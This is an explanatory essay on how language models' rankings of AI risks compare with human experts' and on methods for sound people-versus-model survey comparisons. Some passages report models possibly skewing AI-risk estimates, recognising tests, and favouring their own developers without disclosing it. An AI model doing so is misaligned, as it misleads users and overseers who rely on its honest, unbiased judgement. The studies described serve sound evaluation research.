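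A related concern is circularity, because a model that estimates the danger of AI is judging systems like itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models become more capable and better at recognising tests, their estimates could become systematically biased, or even serve aims other than accuracy. None of the comparisons described here shows this happening, but they could easily miss it, because a slightly low estimate of AI risk would look much like ordinary caution.

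There is also rarely a true answer against which to check estimates, whether they come from models or human experts. Two human panels can disagree more with each other than one of them does with a model. In an earlier study cited by Lorenz and Fritz, two panels estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in creating malicious software with AI's help. The panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0. If the researchers had recruited only the other panel, the model's estimates would have seemed much less like human ones.

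Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust a model's estimate less than a specialist's, even when the model forecasts equally well. They recommend further testing and methods that combine automated estimates with human oversight.

### Similar averages, narrower spread

In both the extinction study and the ransomware studies, the models' answers were more alike than the people's, though partly for different reasons. Kauk compared models from many developers, whereas each simulated panel was one model playing several characters, so its members had all learned from exactly the same data.

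Assigning different characters to a model adds only a little variety to its answers. In the first round of the repeated ransomware study, answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between characters played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same character. After the panels received summaries of their members' views, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. On the earlier question about malicious software, replacing the five different specialists with five identical forecasters changed the panels' estimates by no more than 3 points on average.

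Discussion can also lead a panelist to abandon a correct answer. On the ransom question, one of the five characters played by Claude Opus 4.1 had understood the figure as the human experts did and answered $575,000. After learning that the others had given much lower figures, it changed its answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The panel then agreed more but read the question less accurately. People's answers also converged after discussion, but by Lorenz and Fritz's measure they still disagreed more in the second round than either simulated panel had in the first.

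Individual estimates can also be too narrow. In the tests with known answers, the ranges that simulated experts considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. The human experts in the original ransomware study left more room for extreme damage as the AI became more capable, but the simulated experts showed no such pattern.

Ranges that are too narrow can change the estimate of the risk itself. For quantities such as damage, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a distribution whose mean depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

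mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the baseline for the damage from an attack runs from $1 million to $21 million, with a most likely value of $2 million and a mean of $5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to $1–3 million, the mean falls to $2 million. AI would then seem to have reduced the damage by more than half, although the simulated expert never predicted a reduction.

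Something similar happened in two of the other attack scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, for which the study had only simulated experts. In their estimates, attacks appeared less harmful with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts' answers included the argument that unreliable tools might slow skilled attackers down. But their ranges were also narrow and symmetrical, while the baseline ranges they replaced were wide and lopsided, and that change alone lowers the average.

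## Why chatbots put jobs above ethics and academics did the reverse

Srđević's four chatbots ranked economic disruption above ethics, while his 38 academics did the reverse. The six main possible explanations are overlapping categories, the choice of academics, training text, post-training and the interests of AI companies, a preference for measurable harms, and chance. Nobody has run the experiments that would distinguish between them. On the existing evidence, overlapping categories best explain the academics' ranking, and the printed order of the list best explains the chatbots' ranking. Training text may have added to the difference, but there is little sign that commercial interests or a preference for measurable harms did.

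In *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, Srđević writes that the difference "likely stems from AI's potential to disrupt labor markets through automation". That is a good reason for anyone to worry about jobs, so it doesn't explain why the two groups differ. The academics read the same description of automation and unemployment and ranked it fourth. He attributes their high ranking of ethics to concern about bias, fairness and surveillance, but anyone could share that concern too. Elsewhere he suggests that AI may set priorities from "data patterns or algorithms" that do not match human values. This could explain a difference because it applies only to the chatbots, but he does not say which patterns he means.

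### Overlapping categories

Economic disruption was a fairly concrete harm, but the description of ethics mentioned privacy, which was also a separate item. This overlap could have raised or lowered the ranking of ethics. Someone who has already put privacy first may treat ethics as whatever is left over and give it little weight. Someone else may read ethics as a broad heading that includes privacy and bias, and rank it high. If the chatbots did the first and the academics the second, they could rank the two labels differently while agreeing about every actual harm.

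A modest overlap between ethics and privacy would reverse either order. If slightly more than a quarter of the weight the academics gave ethics was really concern about privacy, the rest of ethics would rank below jobs. For the chatbots, moving slightly more than a quarter of privacy's weight to ethics would put ethics above jobs.

There is some evidence that language models do not reliably identify "ethics" as a category. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), two researchers sorted 1,060 statements about AI's negative effects, taken from news articles, and GPT-4o then sorted the same statements. The team left "ethical risks" and "AI governance risks" out of its main results because GPT-4o was not accurate enough on those categories.

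Both groups read the same list, so this explanation works only if they interpreted it differently, and nobody asked them how they interpreted it. A researcher could test the explanation by deleting "privacy concerns" from the description of ethics for half the respondents. If the academics in that half then ranked jobs above ethics, the overlap caused their original order. If the chatbots' order stayed the same, something else would have to explain their ranking.

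### Academics as a panel

Academics may care more about ethics than other people do, or feel less threatened by automation. People who know a technology well can see its effect on work differently than others do. The Pew Research Center found that 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public.

However, people who work at universities do not always put ethics first. Most of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues also worked at universities or research organisations, yet they named jobs as their greatest worry more often than ethics. They specialised in AI and answered an open question, so the comparison with Srđević's colleagues is only rough. It still suggests that his colleagues' ranking may have more to do with the list he used, or the particular people he asked, than with their being academics.

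The choice of panel also can't explain why the chatbots put jobs second, though it may have made their answer seem more unusual than it was. Researchers could test this by giving the same six items to academics, to people whose jobs AI could automate, and to a random sample of the public. If only the academics put ethics above jobs, the original study found a difference between academics and everyone else, including chatbots.

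### What people write about AI

Models learn from text, so they may rank job losses highly because people write about them so often. Allaham and colleagues' news study offers a rough check on this. It covers English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The team used GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI. The table compares the most common types of effect with the nearest items on Srđević's list.

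| Risk in the news | Share of articles | Nearest item on the list | Chatbots' rank | Academics' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 25.3% | Economic disruption | 2 | 4 |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | None | – | – |
| Privacy | 13.6% | Data privacy and security | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | Ethical and moral considerations | 3 | 2 |

Economic harm appeared in about twice as many news articles as discrimination, and the chatbots happened to weight jobs and ethics in the same ratio. But privacy appeared in barely more articles than discrimination, while the chatbots gave it four times the weight of ethics. News coverage therefore fits the chatbots' ranking of jobs above ethics, but not their ranking of privacy first.

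The news counts also depend on how "ethics" is defined. If it means Allaham and colleagues' broader group of legal and rights-related risks, which included privacy, discrimination and copyright, then it appeared in 32.9% of the articles, more than economic harm did.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into a different set of categories. Social, economic and environmental harms got more coverage than discrimination and toxic content in five of the six countries, including the United States (37.3% versus 20.2%). Israel was the exception, with 25.1% and 25.9%. Privacy and security was the second least common category overall. The two studies drew on the same news database and period, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both also missed many articles behind paywalls.

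Newspapers emphasise different risks. In American outlets with a strong right-wing bias, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles, while social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 25.7%. Some of those articles complained that AI systems were biased against conservatives. What a model learns about AI's dangers could therefore depend on which outlets its developer included in the training data.

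The emphasis also changes with the field. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts about language models in health. The risks they mentioned were mostly poor or false information. That fits the lung-medicine study, in which all five chatbots put errors or over-reliance at the top, although a wrong diagnosis is an obvious danger anyway.

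Other research supports a link between training text and models' opinions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions in three models' training data with the positions the models took on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most of the base models. The different collections of pre-training text also leaned in similar directions, which could help explain why models from different developers agree. But the issues did not include AI, and supporting or opposing a policy is different from ranking its importance.

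*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect because its experiment varied the training text about AI. Models trained on more positive accounts of AI behaved better than the comparison models, and some of the difference remained after identical post-training. The experiment measured behavior, so it doesn't show that training on articles about unemployment would make models rank jobs higher.

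Word frequency alone is a poor guide to a model's first choice. *The One-Word Census* found that models' favourite answer was the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories. When asked to name a vegetable, models chose "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" almost never, even though "potato" is the more common word. Frequency still had some influence, as common words tended to get more answers within a category.

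A model can also mention one thing first and recommend another. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that models shifted towards different brands when asked to recommend one instead of just naming one. The shift existed in base models and grew when developers trained them on preferred answers. A model could likewise mention job losses often without ranking them as the most important risk.

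The best test would use an open model such as OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Researchers could count how often each risk appears in the data, then ask each version to rank the risks many times, listing them in a new random order each time. If the base version already put jobs above ethics, and its ranking of the other risks also matched the counts, training text would be the likely cause. If the order appeared only in later versions, post-training would be the better explanation.

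### Post-training and commercial interests

AI companies have an interest in how chatbots describe AI, and they can influence this through post-training. Post-training often uses a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the chatbot learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models on single-word answers. All ten tended to give common words higher scores when the prompt asked about the "best" thing, and seven did so when it asked about the "worst". Post-training could therefore favour familiar risks without anybody intending it.

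Several studies have found that models favour AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for investment, study, career and business advice without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five suggestions, usually in first place. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0% on average, compared with 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised their estimates by about 10%.

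Models have also been more positive than people about artificial general intelligence. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, 2025) found that seven older models gave average survey ratings between 3.32 and 4.12 out of 5, while the human samples averaged 2.97.

Some models favour their own makers too. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about their own maker, with 0 meaning no special treatment and 1 the most extreme favouritism. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect.

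Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method in *Value Leakage*. They asked the models how likely the AI boom was to collapse, and changed only which company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability of collapse when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and their answers usually didn't disclose the bias. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

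Neither study shows that companies wanted this bias. Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes. A company could train the bias into a model deliberately or introduce it by accident (for example by training on its employees' writing), or the model could learn to protect its maker's reputation without anyone teaching it to. The newest models from the four affected companies were the least biased, perhaps because they had improved or because they recognised the test.

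None of this research asked models to rank AI's risks, and its findings do not clearly predict the chatbots' ranking. A general enthusiasm for AI fits the ranking better than a company's wish to make AI look harmless. A model whose output describes AI as transforming the economy might both recommend AI careers and predict severe disruption to work, while a company hoping to make AI look harmless would hardly want its chatbot to rank privacy and job losses highest.

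Kauk's results are also evidence against the idea that companies train models to play down AI's dangers, since the models he tested typically rated the risk of catastrophe higher than AI researchers did. This evidence is limited because some AI companies warn of catastrophe themselves and may be more willing to discuss it than unemployment or privacy.

Betley and colleagues' method would be a good test for company bias. Researchers could ask a chatbot to rank the harms of a product, or judge a law restricting it, and change only the name of the company that makes the product. If the chatbot's answer changed in favour of its own developer, that would be direct evidence of bias. The test would miss an industry-wide bias, so researchers would also need to compare versions of a model from before and after post-training.

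### Measurable harms

Press coverage of Srđević's study suggested that chatbots prefer risks that can be counted, such as lost jobs, to vaguer ones such as ethics. His study did not test this. The closest statement in his article is a summary of a 2021 report, which found that policymakers were more comfortable managing issues they can measure.

The closest evidence about models is in *BiasScope* (2026), which describes how models that grade answers tend to favour those that look precise, even when the precision is wrong. This evidence is indirect, because favouring precise answers is different from giving more weight to measurable harms.

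The chatbots' ranking offers little support either. Computing power and infrastructure are easy to measure, but the chatbots ranked a shortage of them fourth, just below ethics. Bias is also measurable, for instance by comparing how often a system rejects equally qualified men and women.

This idea is still a guess. To test it fairly, researchers could describe each risk both with and without numbers. One version might say that AI could replace many office workers, and another that it could replace two million. The researchers would do the same for people wrongly refused loans by biased systems. If the numbers consistently raised a risk's rank, the idea would have some support.

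### Chance and the printed order

Srđević recorded one answer from each of four chatbots, so chance could have affected the result. If each chatbot were equally likely to rank jobs above or below ethics, all four would still put them in the same order one time in eight. The four answers are also probably not independent, given how similarly the 105 models in *The One-Word Census* answered.

At least two of the four chatbots almost certainly weighted jobs above ethics, though, so a single odd answer probably did not cause the difference. Srđević pooled the chatbots' weights with a geometric mean, so the pooled ratio of jobs to ethics, about 2.05, is the geometric mean of their individual ratios. If three chatbots had weighted jobs and ethics equally, the fourth would have needed a ratio of about 17.5, which is almost impossible for a reasonably consistent respondent on a scale that stops at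 9.

Chance could also have affected the academics' ranking. Their pooled ratio of ethics to jobs was only 1.36. If individual academics typically differed from that ratio by a factor of three, which the scale labels "moderately more important", the margin of error for a panel of 38 would run from about 0.96 to 1.93. That range includes 1, a tie.

The chatbots' ranking matched the printed order of the list in all six positions, so random variation is a poor explanation for it. The academics filled in the same table without following that order, so the layout explains the difference only if it swayed chatbots more easily. Still, the layout is the only explanation that accounts for the chatbots' whole ranking.

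Researchers could separate the effects of chance and layout by shuffling the items and running some orders more than once. If jobs and ethics swapped places between runs of the same list, chance would be part of the explanation. If whichever was listed first usually ranked higher, the layout would be responsible. If jobs stayed ahead in every order, the cause would have to be the categories or the models.

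### The low rank of governance

The academics ranked governance third and the chatbots ranked it last, an even larger gap. Part of this gap could come from the categories, because regulation is mainly a way of dealing with the other problems. Someone might rank it last among harms but near the top of a list of what society most needs to get right. Repeating the ranking with the category described as "harm caused by weak regulation" would show whether the wording affected the result.

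Using academics as the human panel may also have contributed to the difference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that support for regulating AI was higher among people who knew more about it and among those who saw it as a high risk. Srđević's academics all had some familiarity with AI. But the public also broadly supported regulation, so a panel of ordinary people might not have ranked governance much lower.

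Commercial interests fit this part of the ranking better than they fit the order of jobs and ethics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, records in *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) that OpenAI pressed European officials in 2023 to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Its *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, arguing that it would burden developers and stifle innovation.

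That argument has appeared in the answers of at least some models. For *Assessing the Impact of the European AI Act on Innovation Dynamics*, Nizza interviewed Llama, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about the EU law. Answers from Llama and ChatGPT included the concern that it would stifle innovation, but attitudes differed across the four models. Even if all four had given the same concern, that would not prove that companies had trained it into them, because the industry's arguments also appear in the news and other text that models are trained on.

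Training text is hard to assess as an explanation for governance's low weight because Allaham and colleagues had to drop governance from their counts. Measurability explains it no better than it explained the result for jobs. Chance could easily have swapped governance (0.050) with cultural resistance (0.069), which was just above it. But governance would have needed more than twice its weight to reach third place, so chance is less likely to explain the whole gap. The simplest explanation is the printed order, because governance was the last item on the list.

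### What to expect from current models

Language models are unlikely to keep ranking governance as low as these chatbots did. If the layout of the list caused the low ranking, it should disappear when researchers shuffle the items. The ranking may instead reflect the AI industry's views, which have changed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on the need for some regulation. Newer models will have learned from more text in which AI companies support rules.

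Jobs may be somewhat more likely than not to stay ahead of ethics in chatbots' rankings if "ethics" remains a vague item and privacy is listed separately. News coverage up to 2024 gave economic harm about twice as much space as discrimination, and a model that learned from it could reproduce that emphasis whatever order the items are listed in. Replacing "ethics" with a concrete harm, such as biased decisions about loans or medical care, could easily reverse the result.

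## Checking that a difference or an agreement is real

Small changes in how researchers ask a question can reverse a language model's ranking, so an apparent disagreement between people and chatbots may come from the questionnaire. Srđević gave his academics and chatbots the same questions, but he used only one item order, one phrasing and one answer per chatbot. Kauk took more precautions in his survey of 241 models, though he also used only one phrasing, in English.

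### The same question for everyone

To compare their answers, people and models must be given the same question wording, the same list of risks and the same answer options. Otherwise, a difference between the questions can look like a difference between people and models.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, measured how much the form of a question can matter. He gave eight leading models a Swiss voters' questionnaire about general policy proposals, then asked them to vote on 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. The questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only yes or no, which may explain part of the shift, but Barmettler doubts that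 it could change which party the models agreed with more.

Two tests of chatbots' views on human extinction seem to conflict in a similar way. In September 2026, Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok how AI could wipe out humanity. According to sofokleous10.gr's *How could Artificial Intelligence wipe out humanity?* (2026), all four replied that many experts consider human misuse of AI a more immediate threat than AI itself. Two months later, the models in Kauk's survey almost always chose loss of control as the main cause of a catastrophe, and almost never malicious use.

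The two questions had little in common. HotNews.ro's *Am întrebat inteligența artificială cum ar putea ucide omenirea* describes Business Insider's 230-word prompt, and Kauk publishes his own prompt in full.

| | Business Insider | Kauk |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Four chatbots | 241 models, five runs at each setting |
| Outcome | The end of human life | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power |
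| Whose view | The best available expert analysis | The model's own best judgement |
| Task | Rank the most commonly mentioned scenarios by likelihood | Assume the outcome has happened and pick one main cause |
| Choices | None supplied | Four causes, each with a description |
| Reply | A long explanation, including safeguards | A short answer in a fixed format |

The results are compatible because "more immediate" refers to timing, and a danger can arrive sooner without being the most likely to end humanity. One reply from Gemini included both answers. It described loss of control as the most likely route to catastrophe and misuse as the danger many experts consider more immediate.

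O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, who named malicious use more often than any other worry. Someone who compared this finding only with Business Insider's test might conclude that chatbots agree with the researchers, while someone who compared it only with Kauk might conclude the opposite. To find out which difference between the prompts mattered, researchers could change one feature at a time. For example, they might keep Kauk's four causes and ask some models which is most likely to end humanity and others which is most immediate.

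### Shuffling the items

Shuffling the items shows whether respondents are just following the order on the page. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of order with that of other small changes. They tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of factual questions and three sets about opinions or values. They made several versions of each question that kept its meaning, then calculated the share of versions on which a model gave its most common answer. A score of 1 means the answer never changed.

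| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answer options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Single words, replaced by near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

A score of 0.328 is close to the worst possible. If a question had four options, and each came first equally often, a model that always picked the first would score 0.25. But the score for factual questions is also suspiciously low, since a model that can answer a question correctly should usually pick the right option wherever it appears. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers matched the answers after reordering the options.

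Other studies find anything from a large effect to almost none. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, a 2026 study of a small model with 3.5 billion weights, found that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *AuAu* (2026), a test of models' authoritarian attitudes, reversing the options changed the average score by only 0.03. Model size may explain some of the difference. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the order of the options affected the answers of models with 7 to 8 billion weights, while models with at least 70 billion were robust to it.

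Large models are therefore probably safer, but researchers still need to check rankings separately, because the order of the whole list can affect how a model compares any two items. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, warn that removing a general preference for certain positions does not make the rankings reliable. A model might put jobs above ethics when privacy comes first on the list, and ethics above jobs when privacy comes last. Even if no position had an advantage over many lists, the model would still have no stable view about jobs and ethics.

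Researchers should shuffle lists for people as well as for models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose about equally often from every position in a randomly ordered list. The paper suggests that position bias may be much stronger in people, though confirming this would take a controlled experiment. If researchers shuffled the list only for the models, they could mistake people's habit of choosing the top item for a difference in values.

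Six risks have 720 possible orders, but 12 are enough for a basic check. The researcher starts with any order and moves the first risk to the end, repeating this until there are six orders, then adds the reverse of each. Every risk then appears twice in every position, and comes before any given other risk in half of the orders.

A questionnaire that compares risks in pairs also needs to control for order, because respondents may favor the risk listed first. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, presented each pair to models in both orders and averaged the results. Srđević's table had each pair in only one order.

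### Several phrasings and languages

A result that appears with only one wording may be a reaction to a particular phrase. In Kamal and colleagues' experiment, rewording the instructions changed fewer answers than reordering the options did, but neither altered the opinion statements. Rewriting the description of a risk, such as the mention of privacy under "ethics" in Srđević's list, could have a larger effect.

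Harder tests change more answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and 24 political issues. Varied prompting changed the model's position in 98 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Some of these prompts included an opposing argument, so the changes do not all come from harmless rewording. The least stable model, from Mistral, changed its position on 19 of the 24 issues.

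Translating a question is one way of rewording it. Barmettler asked the models about the Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's official texts. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the referendums and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%.

Language can also change how models compare with one another. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, the model further to the left in English was further to the right in Spanish or French, with the number depending on the language and on whether the questions were about economic or social issues. Some of the pairs had very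 similar scores, so these reversals may mean little. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found hardly any differences across five western European languages.

Asking models questions in people's own language does not necessarily bring the models' answers closer to those people's answers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a survey about whether a chatbot should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the country. Among medical professionals, 57% of Americans preferred adaptation, compared with 35% of Germans. The models showed the opposite pattern, favouring consistency when prompted in English and adaptation when prompted in German.

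### Repeating the question

In Kauk's survey, chance accounted for nearly half of the variation between single answers, so a study needs several runs. The number depends on how small a difference it wants to detect. If a chatbot puts jobs above ethics in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the approximate margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose jobs come out ahead in 14 of 20 runs, or 70%. The margin of error is 20 percentage points, so the chatbot's true rate could be from about 50% to 90%. With 100 runs and the same share, the margin falls to 9 points.

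Researchers can remove most of the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. Temperature controls how freely the model departs from its most probable words. Barmettler and Kamal and colleagues did this so that any change in the answers would come from the prompt. But a near-tie then looks like a firm opinion. A model that gives "jobs" a probability of 51% and "ethics" 49% will answer "jobs" every time, just like a model that gives "jobs" 99%.

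Repeating a biased questionnaire also doesn't correct the bias. If the printed order influences a chatbot's answers, it will do so in every run, so researchers should vary the order and phrasing across runs.

### Recording the model and turning off web search

"ChatGPT" is a product name, and the model behind it changes. Unless a study reports the exact version it tested, nobody can tell whether a later study with a different result found an error or tested a different model. The direction in which answers will shift between versions is hard to predict. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of models from different dates on the Swiss questionnaire, and the newer model had moved one way politically in six pairs and the opposite way in the other six.

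Even a model's public name may not be enough to identify it, because developers can alter a model without renaming it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore recorded the identifier that the developer's software returned with every answer. Settings such as the temperature, the length of reasoning and any hidden instructions also matter. For open models, researchers should also record which company ran the model, since companies' default settings can differ. The answers in Kauk's survey came from 64 such companies, and 60 of his 241 models answered through more than one.

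A chatbot that can search the web may also find a published survey of experts and repeat its ranking, in which case the researcher would be comparing people with a summary of other people's answers. Kauk turned search off and excluded five models that always answer through a live search. No one seems to have measured how much search changes chatbots' rankings of AI risks, but a study could easily do so by asking the same questions with search on and off.

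Turning search off does not remove what a model learned in training. Barmettler worried that models might have learned the results of old referendums this way, so he compared how often each model matched the public's decision on votes held before and after its release. Llama 4 Maverick matched it on 75.0% of the earlier votes and 62.5% of the later ones. Command A matched it on 80.0% of the earlier votes and 75.0% of the later ones. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of memory. For AI risks, researchers could use human answers first published after the models' release.

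### Counting refusals

Models sometimes refuse to answer, and leaving out those refusals can change the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's referendum questions in German when it received only a short summary, but 13% when it received the full official text. Grok 4.20 instead refused more often with longer texts in German and French.

The way refusals are counted can change a result considerably. Mistral Large refused 42% of the Romansh questions and voted yes on 82% of those it answered. If each refusal had counted as a no, the yes share would have been about 48%. A reader who saw only the 82% would think the model strongly favoured the proposals.

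Researchers should publish the number of refusals for each model and version of the question, and check whether the main result changes when they count refusals differently. Kauk reports that 96.7% of his requests produced valid answers, so refusals could not have changed his overall result much. Researchers should do the same for people who skip a question or answer "don't know". If people have a "don't know" option and models do not, the models have to give an opinion where a person could decline to.

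### How much people agree with one another

Any measure of agreement between people and models needs a human baseline, which is the level of agreement among people who do the same task. A correlation of 0.5 between people and models would be impressive if two people typically reached only 0.2.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) provides such a baseline for business decisions. Sixteen managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated ten pieces of business advice written by another model, scoring each from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as how well it was justified. The average rank correlation between two managers was 0.158, while the correlation between Claude's ratings and the managers' average ratings was 0.715.

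Those two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging raises the second one. Each manager's ratings combine a view that the managers share with personal tastes and slips. When 16 managers' ratings are averaged, much of the personal part cancels out, and the shared view becomes easier to match. If *r* is the average correlation between two people and *k* is the number of people, a model's typical correlation with one person is roughly:

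correlation with the average × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

For the managers, the square root is 0.46, so Claude's correlation with a single manager would be about 0.33. Similarly, one manager's correlation with the average of the other 15 would be about 0.34. Claude therefore agreed with the managers about twice as well as they agreed with one another, whether the comparison is with a single manager or with an average of managers. The published figures might suggest that it agreed four or five times as well.

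Ozturk Birim and colleagues go too far when they write that Claude matched the group's view more consistently than any single manager matched another. The correlations between pairs of managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88, so at least one pair agreed more closely than Claude did with the managers' average. The managers also gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation to compare and may have lowered their correlations. Claude ranked the advice in much the same order as the managers but was much stricter, with an average score of 3.53 against their 4.58.

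Srđević's correlation of 0.49 between academics and chatbots has no such baseline. With the academics' individual answers, he could repeatedly pick four academics at random, pool their weights and correlate their ranking with that of the other 34. If these correlations were usually about 0.5 over thousands of draws, the chatbots' ranking would be no more unusual than that of four randomly chosen academics, but if they were usually about 0.9, the chatbots' ranking would differ by more than the small size of the panel could explain.

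Agreement among models should also be compared with agreement among people. On Barmettler's questionnaire, 19 models from different families had an average agreement score of 92.3% with one another, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party, who had joined it partly because they agreed.

### Consistent answers and good judgement

A respondent can get a low consistency ratio in AHP without judging well. Suppose a respondent ignores what the six challenges on Srđević's list mean and favours whichever comes first. The respondent enters 2 for neighbours on the list, 3 for challenges two places apart, and so on up to 6. The consistency ratio is about 0.02, well below the usual limit of 0.10 and lower than any of the four chatbots' ratios. The same rule gives exactly the same ratio for all 720 possible orders of the challenges, including the reverse of the list, although these rankings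 contradict one another.

People who pass the test can also be wrong about questions with known answers. In the legal exercise by Han and colleagues, one pair of law students had a ratio of 0.069 on a multiple-choice task, well within the limit, but their final answers matched the reference answers only 60% of the time.

A chatbot can achieve a low ratio even more easily if it makes all the comparisons in one reply, because it can fit later answers to earlier ones. Asking for each comparison in a new conversation prevents this. Consistency across separate conversations would at least suggest that the model has a stable tendency, though that tendency could still be a poor one.

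Pairwise comparisons are still useful. Licht and colleagues tested models on texts that people had already compared, such as political advertisements that varied in how negative they were. Asking the models to compare texts in pairs gave better measurements than asking them for a score from 1 to 9, because the scores bunched around a few numbers. One large Llama model gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Scoring improved further when the researchers averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

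Researchers have no correct ranking of AI risks to check responses against, but they can include a few comparisons with an obvious answer. For example, a leak of one clinic's appointment list is less serious than a leak of a whole country's medical records. A respondent who gets several of these wrong is probably not judging importance.

### A protocol for a sound comparison

For a list of six risks, a researcher could proceed as follows:

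1. Decide whether the question is about likelihood, severity, worry or priority, and write down in advance what result would count as a difference.
2. Give people and models the same text, the same choices and the same "don't know" option.
3. Prepare 12 orders of the list and three phrasings, which make 36 versions, and translate them if the people will answer in several languages.
4. Give each person one version at random, and each model every version five times in new conversations, for 180 answers per model and language.
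5. Turn web search off, and save the date, exact model, provider, settings and full replies.
6. Add a few comparisons with obvious answers, and report refusals and "don't know" answers for people and models alike.
7. Compare the models with the people, then compare random groups of people of the same size with the rest.

Software can handle much of this. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that shuffles questions and answer options, rewords questions, and adds or removes the option to decline. Kauk paid about a cent per request. At that price, 180 answers from a model would cost around $2, so the main expense would be recruiting enough people.

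## What agreement between people and models shows

Agreement between people and language models is weak evidence that their shared ranking of AI risks is right, because the models learned about those risks largely from what people wrote. Agreement also doesn't show that models can replace people in surveys, or that a model will act on the priorities it states. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because it can result from which people were surveyed, how the question was worded, or a model using information that the people lacked.

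### Why a model is not a second opinion

Suppose a panel of experts has an 80% chance of correctly judging which of two AI risks is worse, and a model gives the same answer. If the model is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the experts', the chance that the shared answer is right rises to 94%. If the model only repeats what the experts have published, the chance stays at 80%. If it repeats them half the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance rises to 86%.

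The models in Kauk's survey probably often repeated published estimates. They mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and more models may have referred to such sources in reasoning that he did not analyse. A model can also repeat an estimate it learned in training without mentioning any source.

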